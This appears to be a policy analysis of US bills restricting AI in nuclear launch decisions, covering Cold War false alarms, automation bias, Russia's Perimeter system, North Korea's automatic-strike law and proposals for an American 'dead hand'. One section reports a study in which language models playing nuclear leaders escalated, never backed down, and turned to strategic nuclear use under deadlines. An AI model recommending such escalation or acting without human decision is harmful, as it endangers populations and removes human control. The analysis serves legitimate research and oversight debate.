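The Coons-Reed ban binds the secretary of defense and Gillibrand's binds the Department of Defense, but neither mentions the president. That omission may never matter, because a president needs the department's people and equipment to launch anything. However, a president determined to automate a launch could argue that Congress had restricted only a subordinate, and that the subordinate must obey the commander in chief.

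Both bills also replace the 2023 bill's spending ban with a direct prohibition. A prohibition is clearer to an officer deciding whether an order is legal, but it gives budget staff and auditors less to check. Congress could use both methods in the same section.

The present administration has already shown that either method can be limited. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, it has responded to parts of the FY2026 act by denying that Congress has the authority to limit its power, or by refusing outright to follow congressional direction. If the president considered a ban unconstitutional, its effect would depend on how far Congress was willing to go to enforce it.

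### The House and the final act

The House bill, H.R. 8800, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dates from May 13, 2026. War on the Rocks reports that the House narrowly passed its version in July. It is unclear whether that version contains a clause on AI and nuclear launch. If it does not, the House would have to accept the Senate committee's language in negotiations.

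The Senate has not passed its own version. Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran, and the motion to take it up was withdrawn on July 23, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Congress then left at the end of September for the midterm elections. In the Senate, only a committee has approved the nuclear clause. The clause could still become law, since negotiators have worked from a Senate committee's text in several recent years when the Senate failed to pass its bill.

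In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) judged the act's future uncertain because of disputes over total defense spending and Iran, and because Democrats had won control of both chambers from January. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the defense policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time".

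In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders expected to release the final package within days and had agreed to attach measures on exports of AI chips to China. Neither chamber had yet voted on it. Negotiators could still keep the nuclear clause in the committee's draft, drop it, or soften it into another statement of policy. In 2025, according to the same article, the White House backed a lobbying effort by the chipmaker Nvidia that removed an earlier chip measure from the defense package. If Congress adjourned without passing the act, the clause and all the stand-alone bills would lapse in January 2027, leaving section 1638 as the law.

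### Five situations

To show how these texts differ in practice, the table applies four of them to particular cases as if each were in force. The entries for the Senate draft rest on the assumption that the committee kept the Coons-Reed definitions.

| Situation | 2023 bill | Section 1638 | Senate committee text | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes the targets | Probably legal | Legal; Congress encourages better planning tools | Legal | Open: a proposal may or may not be "selection" |
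| Software authenticates the order | Legal | Legal, but against policy if it weakens the check | Probably legal | Probably legal; open if the check is part of "execution" |
| A leader accepts a machine's launch recommendation within minutes | Legal | Legal | Probably legal; open whether advice is used "for the decision" | Probably legal; open if the advice includes targets |
| A system retaliates after the leadership is dead | Open: it may not "select" its targets | Against policy if it uses AI, but not illegal | Probably illegal; open whether arming it was the decision | Illegal if it uses AI; open for a simple trigger |
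| An uncrewed carrier steers itself after a human order | Legal if people control the target, time and manner of use | Legal | Legal, unless the carrier decides when to detonate | Legal, unless AI triggers the warhead |

**Proposed targets.** Only Gillibrand's bill might restrict software that proposes targets, depending on how "select" is interpreted. An officer who approves a machine's list has arguably selected the targets. The bill supports this reading because elsewhere it treats "target recommendation" as a separate activity that a senior official may approve. Gillibrand's own announcement, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026), supports a broader restriction, saying the bill would prohibit the use of AI "to target or launch nuclear weapons". It would also be hard to maintain that an officer had selected the targets if software reduced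 10,000 possible sites to 200 and the officer approved all of them in an afternoon. A drafter who wanted to exclude AI altogether could ban its use "to select or recommend" targets.

**Authentication.** Most code checking is ordinary computing and would not count as AI under any of these texts. A program that judges whether an order is genuine from its wording, its timing or the sender's voice is a harder case. Only Section 1638 mentions this step, and it opposes only AI use that would compromise the check. Under Gillibrand's bill, the Pentagon could argue that detecting forged orders is information assurance and so falls under the cybersecurity exception. A critic could answer that crews authenticate an order as part of carrying it out, so AI that does this helps execute the launch. None of the four texts clearly covers the worst outcome, in which the program accepts a false order and human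 crews obey it. The crews would be acting without a decision by an authorized person, even though no one had used AI to make that decision.

A president who follows a machine's recommendation within three minutes would satisfy the 2023 bill and section 1638, because a person has decided and people carry out the order. It is less clear whether the Senate text allows this. A strict reader could conclude that it bans such recommendations, because a leader uses them to make a decision. But that reading would also ban AI in early warning, since presidents would use warnings to make the same decision, and the committee is unlikely to have intended that in a law meant to expand military AI.

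Gillibrand's bill comes closest to setting a standard for the quality of the decision. For each approved high-consequence use, an accountable person must have training in the system's limits, enough information to understand the basis for its main outputs, and a "practical ability" to override it. The bill's definition of such uses mentions nuclear command and control, but its mandatory list includes only targeting and launch, so the secretary of defense would probably have to add launch advice. Even then, the requirement would suit a nuclear launch poorly, because the accountable person is the president, whom the secretary cannot order to attend training. The bill also requires access to information only "to the extent technically feasible". None of the four texts sets a minimum time for deliberation, and a fixed minimum would be hard to defend while presidents keep the option to launch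 on warning.

**Retaliation without leaders.** The Coons-Reed bill in the Senate is the strongest of the four on this point because it covers "autonomy" as well as AI, and defines autonomy to include any capability that "enables a particular action of a system to be automatic". That would include a crude device that fires when sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with Washington is lost. Gillibrand's nuclear clause covers only AI. Her bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which describes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions by modeling their surroundings and drawing inferences from those models. A device that follows two or three fixed rules might fall outside that definition, although it could be just as dangerous. Her separate ban on autonomous weapons might cover the device but, as with the 2023 bill, it is unclear whether such a device "selects"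 its targets.

The Senate text leaves a different gap. A president who armed the system during a crisis could claim to have made the decision in advance, leaving the machine only to detect that the conditions had been met. It seems more natural to read "initiate" as referring to the moment of launch, when no person would be deciding anything, but a government that wanted the system could argue otherwise. The 2023 bill handled this better because its definition of meaningful human control required a person to control the time of use. Adding that requirement to the Senate text would close the gap.

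An uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon may travel for hours or days after a person has ordered the attack. None of the four texts forbids the vehicle from steering itself to a target that a person has chosen, but they differ on detonation. The original Coons-Reed clause covers only the decision to launch, so it would allow a vehicle launched by a person to decide when to detonate its weapon. The committee's reference to detonation would prevent this. It should not affect ordinary warheads, whose fuzes also set them off automatically, because a fuze carries out a decision that a person has already made.

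Gillibrand's bill has no such safeguard for fuzes, since it bans AI from executing a detonation even if a human decided on it. The ban would not affect a simple altitude sensor, but it could rule out a fuze that used AI to choose the best moment to explode over a target set by humans. The remaining difficulty under the Senate text is a carrier that waits near its target and attacks if it loses contact with its commanders. The carrier would in effect be deciding whether to detonate, though its owner could describe this as steering and following orders.

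## The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 and what human approval can prevent

Whether any of these measures would make an accidental nuclear war less likely depends on how people respond to false alarms. The best evidence comes from those in the American and Soviet warning systems between 1979 and 1983. Each time, people rejected the alarm, but they did so well before anyone asked a national leader for a decision.

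### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that processes missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. In the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a detailed account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter.

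According to Brown, NORAD's staff at first could not tell that the attack was simulated and began the procedures for a real one. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected none. Satellites had detected no launches either. The Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president, and the participants rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

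In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown wrote within weeks of the event and with full access to the facts, but he was defending the system's performance.

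The cause of the failure is less certain than the popular account, in which someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer ruled out a repeat. But the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes two incidents on consecutive days in March 1980 in which test data again entered the system as real.

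The best-known story about that night comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). According to Gates, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Odom's notes, published in 2020, cast doubt on whether the call happened, and Brzezinski may have conflated two alarms. If the story is roughly right, the most senior person to hear the warning believed it more readily than the officers who could see the sensor data.

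### The faulty chip of June 1980

A 46-cent chip that failed caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, using the format of a real warning with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

Early on June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the command ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines in less than two minutes. Its staff also called NORAD, where nobody had seen a launch because NORAD's screens got their data by another route. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

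*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, and the numbers differed between command posts and did not follow the sequence of a real attack.

Closing the incident still took more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but this led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post as a precaution. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper from that month, notes that the Atlantic commander wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. The senators found "an air of confusion" and asked whether the same officers would have recognized a real attack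 if stray data had preceded it.

NORAD then installed a software check to catch the error if it recurred. It did on June 6, but the check did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Duty officers at the Pentagon convened a conference within two minutes, and NORAD at once declared that it had no confidence in the displays.

Official investigators disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) claimed that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They have the better case on that narrow question, since no one had ever convened the conference that includes the president. But according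 to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

Long experience of false alarms probably helped the officers. From January 1979 through June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Anyone with that experience has good reason to doubt the next alarm, but might also dismiss a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent that.

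### Petrov's report of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that tension with the West was high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov's computer reported the launch of an American land-based missile, then of four more. He told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false.

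Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 alarm false. His main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have confirmed an attack until minutes after the satellites reported it, so at first he had only his own reasoning to go on. Exactly how long he took is uncertain, but his superiors would have needed part of a missile's half-hour flight to act on his report.

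Petrov controlled no missiles, though popular accounts often credit him with refusing to launch. His job was to assess warnings and report them, and the alert also went automatically to higher command centers. Pavel Podvig, writing for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), accepts Petrov's account and praises his judgment but doubts that he averted a nuclear war. The claim that he did assumes the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning. Chatham House describes a smaller danger, that reporting the attack as real could have led to a preliminary command readying the system for a launch order. Other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, and Petrov gave them an informed reason to doubt the signal on their own screens.

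### What a final sign-off would have secured

A law requiring only a final human decision would not have changed the outcome of these alarms, because duty officers stopped them before they reached the person who would have had to decide. The officers could compare a processed warning with the sensor data behind it, and they knew what a real attack should look like and how their equipment tended to fail. A president who joins a conference call minutes before having to decide has none of these advantages.

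A government could therefore obey such a law and still lose the human checks that exposed the false alarms. If software merged the satellite and radar data, judged the threat and briefed the president directly, the president would still decide, so the arrangement would probably satisfy the Senate committee's text. But if a fault lay between the software and the president's screen, as one did between NORAD's computers and the other command posts in 1980, the president would see 200 missiles and nobody would be able to notice that the sensors had detected none. The Pentagon's 2022 promise offers more protection because it also covers warning and advice. It is still a promise rather than a law, although according to Hays, General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command repeated it to the Senate in March 2025.

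A law requiring final human approval would still prevent the most direct way a false alarm could lead to disaster, which is a machine launching on its own. In November 1979, a machine set to launch when the screens showed a mass attack could have fired within the first minute, while NORAD's staff still believed the display. If a person has to decide, officers have time to find the mistake. The law would not help if they failed to find it and the president believed the warning.

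The alarms are also weak evidence that people are reliable in general. A person may have caused the 1979 alarm, and since no attack ever came, nobody knows how often officers would have mistaken a real attack for an error. Part of the remedy in 1980 was more automation. NORAD added programs that checked whether outgoing messages matched incoming data, a comparison that software does well.

### When approval becomes a formality

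Critics of human approval laws can argue that a leader under pressure will approve whatever the machine recommends. The leader would have a few minutes to decide, and the advisers would be relying on the same system. Refusing would mean risking the country on a hunch that a usually reliable system had made a mistake.

The psychological basis for this worry is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or to follow the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission).

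*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid had not announced, and some followed its wrong advice even though their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. By contrast, the duty officers of 1980 trusted the sensors over the missile count.

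In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore reduce the problem, but a short briefing could make it worse. Answering a survey is nothing like facing a nuclear alert, so the result shows how knowledge of AI tends to affect reliance on it but cannot predict how often a president would defer to it.

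The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that such deference can leave a person merely observing the machine's decisions instead of making them. The memo recommends testing AI systems with their human operators in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. These tests would take place in peacetime, so they would not delay decisions during an attack.

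### What language models did in simulated crises

What a machine would recommend matters if leaders might defer to it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

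On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. They picked from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, described in words without numbers or rankings. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told.

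Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The effect of deadlines is the most relevant finding for a launch decision. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Payne describes one model as seemingly passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. If real decision aids behaved like this, tests without time pressure could be a very poor guide to their advice in a crisis.

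In this study, the models played leaders in a game that someone had to win, and nobody tested whether a human would have followed their choices. The win rates come from only 12 games per model against its rivals, and newer versions have since replaced all three models. A military would presumably adapt a model before using it. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. The two studies give a reason to distrust untested machine advice, but they don't show how likely a president is to accept it.

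### What a stronger law could require

A legislature that wanted human approval to be more than a formality could regulate the decision-maker's information and time. Every such rule would limit the option to launch before enemy missiles land.

The best-supported addition is a requirement for independent warning sources. A law could make the existing American cross-check between satellites and radars a condition of any launch on warning. After the June alarms, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, Strategic Air Command was not to raise its readiness until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. The law would also have to ensure that a person can see each source separately. Otherwise both could pass through one program, and a fault there would corrupt both.

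In an attack by land-based missiles, waiting for radar would delay a response by several minutes. A bigger problem is that an enemy could destroy the radars first. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could wipe out many ground sensors and command posts early in a war. A strict rule would then block a prompt response to a real attack and give the enemy a reason to strike the radars. Drafters could reduce this problem by letting a confirmed nuclear explosion count as the second source.

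A minimum time for deliberation would address haste more directly. Officers needed six to eight minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm, so a law might require the president to wait at least eight minutes after the first warning. But if a submarine fired from near the coast, that wait would take up about half the missile's flight and could make it impossible to launch a response before impact. Supporters of the rule might welcome that, but they should then defend it as a proposal to end launch on warning in the fastest attacks.

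Disclosing that advice came from a machine would take far less time. A rule could require officers to tell the president which conclusions came from software, whether the sensors agreed and whether any officer disagreed. One sentence would be enough, such as "The software indicates an attack, but the radars show nothing." In a fast attack, even a short explanation would compete with other information for the president's attention, and once AI is part of every warning, a standard label would soon stop being informative. A president who had heard too many caveats might also reject a true warning. The rule would work best if it required officers to report disagreement between sources, not merely the use of AI.

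Requiring more than one approver would add another chance for someone to object, but how much safety this adds depends on whether the approvers make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two officials would accept a false warning 10 percent of the time. Both would accept it 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always erred together. The chance that both accept is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each official's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 5.5 percent. A second official looking at the same faulty screen would therefore add little protection, so that official should have separate access to the sensor data.

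The drawback of requiring two officials to approve is that both must be alive, reachable and able to agree in time. If each could be reached in 90 percent of surprise attacks, independently of the other, both could be reached in only 81 percent. But an attack on the capital might cut off both at once. Giving a second person a veto would also end the president's sole authority, so this rule would be harder to defend constitutionally than a ban on machine decisions.

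Most of these drawbacks disappear once nuclear weapons have exploded on a country's territory, because a false alarm is then no longer the main danger. A legislature could apply the stricter standard only to launches before a confirmed explosion and require only a simple human decision afterward. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike would lose little under this rule, but one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack would lose much more.

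## Perimeter and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a command system called Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. North Korea wrote a similar idea into law in 2022.

### How Perimeter works

Around 1970, Soviet planners decided to rely on retaliating after an attack had landed. One reason, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, was that the Soviet Union had no forward radars that could detect missiles early enough to give its leaders several minutes to decide. Launch orders therefore had to get through even after nuclear weapons had hit Moscow. Accounts by veterans and historians suggest a procedure with six steps:

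1. The early-warning system reports an attack, and the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call. It probably includes the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone.
2. If the participants agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. In peacetime the missile forces are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command removes that barrier. It also authorizes a reserve command post to order a launch later under certain conditions.
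3. The reserve post looks for nuclear explosions on home territory, using seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors.
4. The post checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. If it can, the leaders decide whether to retaliate, and they may choose not to.
5. If it has lost contact with both, the post issues a launch order.
6. A buried radio antenna sends the order to command rockets, which carry transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order directly to the missiles, which launch without any help from local crews.

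American intelligence tracked a test of the last step on November 13, 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. Blair (1993) reconstructed the test in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details.

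Because the post waits for explosions, a false alarm like the one Petrov received could not have set off a launch by itself. Gennady Khromov, who worked on strategic programs for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, confirmed in handwritten notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) that commanders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

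### Whether a human must still act

The command rockets are well documented, but accounts of the fifth step conflict. According to Blair, the post needed only a small team to perform "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was automated. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) drew on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. In Thompson's account, the loss of contact transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, so a person would still have decided whether to launch.

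Podvig considers the crew's degree of autonomy unknown. He cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The documents also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this mode. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green likewise mention former officials who said the Soviet Union investigated and perhaps developed a dead hand but never deployed it.

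These accounts are easier to reconcile if "Perimeter" refers to the command rockets and the reserve post, and "Dead Hand" refers to an automatic mode that the leadership rejected. Podvig's documents are better evidence on this point than recollections, so someone in the bunker probably had to assess the situation before launching. But the equipment may still have had an automatic mode, even if the leadership decided not to use it.

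The system's present state is even less certain. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, claimed in 2018 that Russia had modernized Perimeter, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* (2018). He left that post in 1996, and his claim does not establish what the crew does now. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has also mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming missiles, which would not require waiting for explosions. Podvig suspects the basic procedure has stayed the same, because the geography that limits Russia's warning time has not changed.

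Whether Perimeter would comply with a human approval law depends on whether its crew must judge if an attack has destroyed the leadership and may decline to launch, or only carries out a mechanical procedure once the sensors indicate an attack. In the second case, a human is in the loop but makes no decision. Even if the crew had that discretion, a US version of the system would go against the policy in section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, because the missiles would launch without any action by their own crews.

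### What North Korea's law says

North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons and sets out the response to an attack that threatens his control of them. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under an "operation plan decided in advance", if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces".

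Translations of the law differ on whether a strike is required and what could trigger it. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* (2022), relaying the South Korean agency Yonhap, reports that a strike "can be" carried out if the command system is "in danger of an attack". The news site CounterVortex has "will be carried out" and "in danger of being attacked". "Can" would permit commanders to strike, whereas "shall" and "will" suggest an obligation. "In danger of an attack" would also allow a strike before any attack had happened, so a false warning could be enough.

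The stricter wording, in which an attack has already put the command system in danger, is probably closer to the official meaning. Reuters quotes it from KCNA, the state news agency, in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, carried by Lincoln Daily News. The law's list of five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons also supports this reading. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, that list includes an attack on the nuclear command that "has been carried out or is imminent", while the automatic clause apparently does not cover imminent attacks.

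Even so, the trigger is much looser than Perimeter's. A conventional missile that hit a command bunker could satisfy the clause, which doesn't require a nuclear explosion on North Korean soil, Kim's death or a complete loss of contact with him.

The clause does not specify whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to people following standing orders. Most of the evidence points to people. Officers can carry out a plan "decided in advance", and the law sets up a nuclear command whose members Kim appoints. Bulin reports in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that Article 89 of the constitution, as amended in March 2026, lets Kim delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to that command. A machine launching by itself would not need delegated authority. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, also describes exercises in which North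 Korean forces practice authenticating orders, as human crews would have to. This evidence does not rule out a machine, but the law gives no good reason to assume that one exists.

Some coverage has confused the law with the constitution. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* reports that the revised constitution requires an automatic strike if an attack kills Kim, and links the change to the killing of Iran's leaders earlier in 2026. But the sentence it quotes comes from the nuclear forces law, where it already appeared in 2022. The power to delegate was new in 2026. North Korea published the full constitution in November, and Reddy's (2026) *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* reports that the text confirms earlier accounts of Kim's greater authority.

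The Iranian killings may explain why Kim wanted a clearer line of delegation, but they cannot explain the automatic clause. A likelier cause is South Korea's "Kill Chain" strategy of striking first if a North Korean attack seems imminent, which Kim cited as a threat when the law was passed. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes the law's command provisions as a balancing act. A leader who keeps all authority may die before giving an order, but sharing it requires trusting subordinates.

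National law can therefore work against human approval at the moment of use. Under a human approval law, an American officer would have to refuse to launch unless a person had decided to, whereas a North Korean officer who waited for such a decision after an attack on the command system might be breaking the law. The North Korean officer could still doubt the report of an attack, but the words "immediately" and "shall" in the law discourage doing so. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could raise the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation.

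### The deterrence argument for automatic retaliation

The case against a human approval law is that forbidding automatic retaliation makes a surprise attack more tempting. If only the leader can order retaliation, an enemy might prevent it by killing the leader. Passing the authority to surviving officers helps, but the enemy might still hope that they would hesitate, because retaliation could no longer save their country. If retaliation were automatic, the enemy could not hope for such hesitation.

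*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments on nuclear threats. In the first questionnaire, some participants read that a computer, not Vladimir Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the second, given to about 1,060 members of the British public, because a real system might well include an override. They expected the change to narrow the difference between automated and ordinary threats. If they are right, an automatic system deters less once its owner adds a way to stop it.

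Automatic retaliation might also make a leader who receives a warning of attack more patient. According to Thompson, Soviet leaders who saw an ambiguous signal could switch on Perimeter and wait, because an explosion at home is far easier to confirm than a distant launch. Yarynich said the system existed "to avoid a tragic mistake".

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a leader thinks a warning has a probability q of being real, and that a state which waits will still be able to retaliate with probability s. Let F be the harm of launching on a false alarm and L the harm of losing the ability to retaliate. Launching early looks better if

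q(1 − s)L > (1 − q)F,

which means that q must exceed F / (F + (1 − s)L). If the leader considers the two harms equal and has only a 20 percent chance of being able to retaliate later, launching looks better once the warning seems more than 56 percent likely to be real. With a 90 percent chance, the threshold rises to 91 percent. A leader who was certain of being able to retaliate later would have no reason to launch early at all.

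This is a good argument for making sure a state can retaliate after an attack, but automation is only one way to do that. Submarines, spare command posts and officers with delegated authority also raise s. Few weapons need to survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, yet calculated that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. If a state already has surviving weapons and people who can order their use, automation only adds protection against the chance that those people refuse.

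Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the system. The Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States, so although Perimeter could have restrained Soviet leaders, it could hardly have deterred Americans who had never heard of it. North Korea avoided this problem by publishing its law.

RAND, an American research institute, describes three paths to accidental nuclear war, one of which is the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack. In a conventional war, bombs or cyberattacks might cut communications with the leadership, and an accidental nuclear explosion might then meet the system's remaining condition for retaliation. A person could recognize the explosion as an accident, but a machine would do so only if its designers had foreseen the possibility. Keeping the system switched off in peacetime limits the danger to crises, when such accidents are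 more likely.

The argument for automation is therefore weak for a state whose submarines can survive an attack. It is stronger for a state such as North Korea, which has a small arsenal, one leader with all the authority and enemies who openly plan to strike its command posts. But such a state is also more likely to suffer conventional attacks on its command system, any of which could trigger automatic retaliation by mistake.

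### A proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, made a similar case for the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, leave too little time to detect an attack and respond. A president might have six minutes at most to decide. They considered three options: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, or pushing rivals to negotiate by threatening them with equally short warning. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved and direct the forces to carry one out.

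They presented this as a possibility and admitted its difficulties. They wrote that AI has failed in many ways and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition the way a program learns Go. They were mainly concerned that neither the existing modernization plan nor its critics had dealt with the loss of decision time.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* made a more definite proposal. Each new president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorize the strike itself. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and warn the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree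 at each step before the data moved to the next, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

In *Strangelove redux*, a reply in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) noted "eerie similarities" between the American proposal and the Soviet system. The American proposal is worse in one respect. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, but the proposal's automatic mode would act on the detection of incoming weapons. This would automate launch on warning, leaving no one to catch false alarms as people did in 1979 and 1980.

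Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom the later article quotes, objected that a call for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" was too vague to assess. They objected equally to critics who merely called the idea crazy, and wanted a debate about the technical advantages and drawbacks of particular uses. The later article partly answers this objection by describing the modes and the cross-checks. But algorithms that share training data or a sensor can make the same errors, so cross-checks between them may miss a mistake, just as a second official looking at the same faulty screen may.

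It is also unclear whether the system would solve the problem that prompted it. Lowther and McGiffin worry about missiles that American sensors have trouble detecting, but faster software cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. Better detection would help the system, but it would also help a president. They also object that riding out an attack would mean the deaths of many Americans. Automatic retaliation would not prevent those deaths if deterrence failed, because it would not intercept any missiles. It would mainly save weapons and command posts that might otherwise be lost. The first alternative they list, forces that survive an attack, would do the same while leaving the decision to a person.

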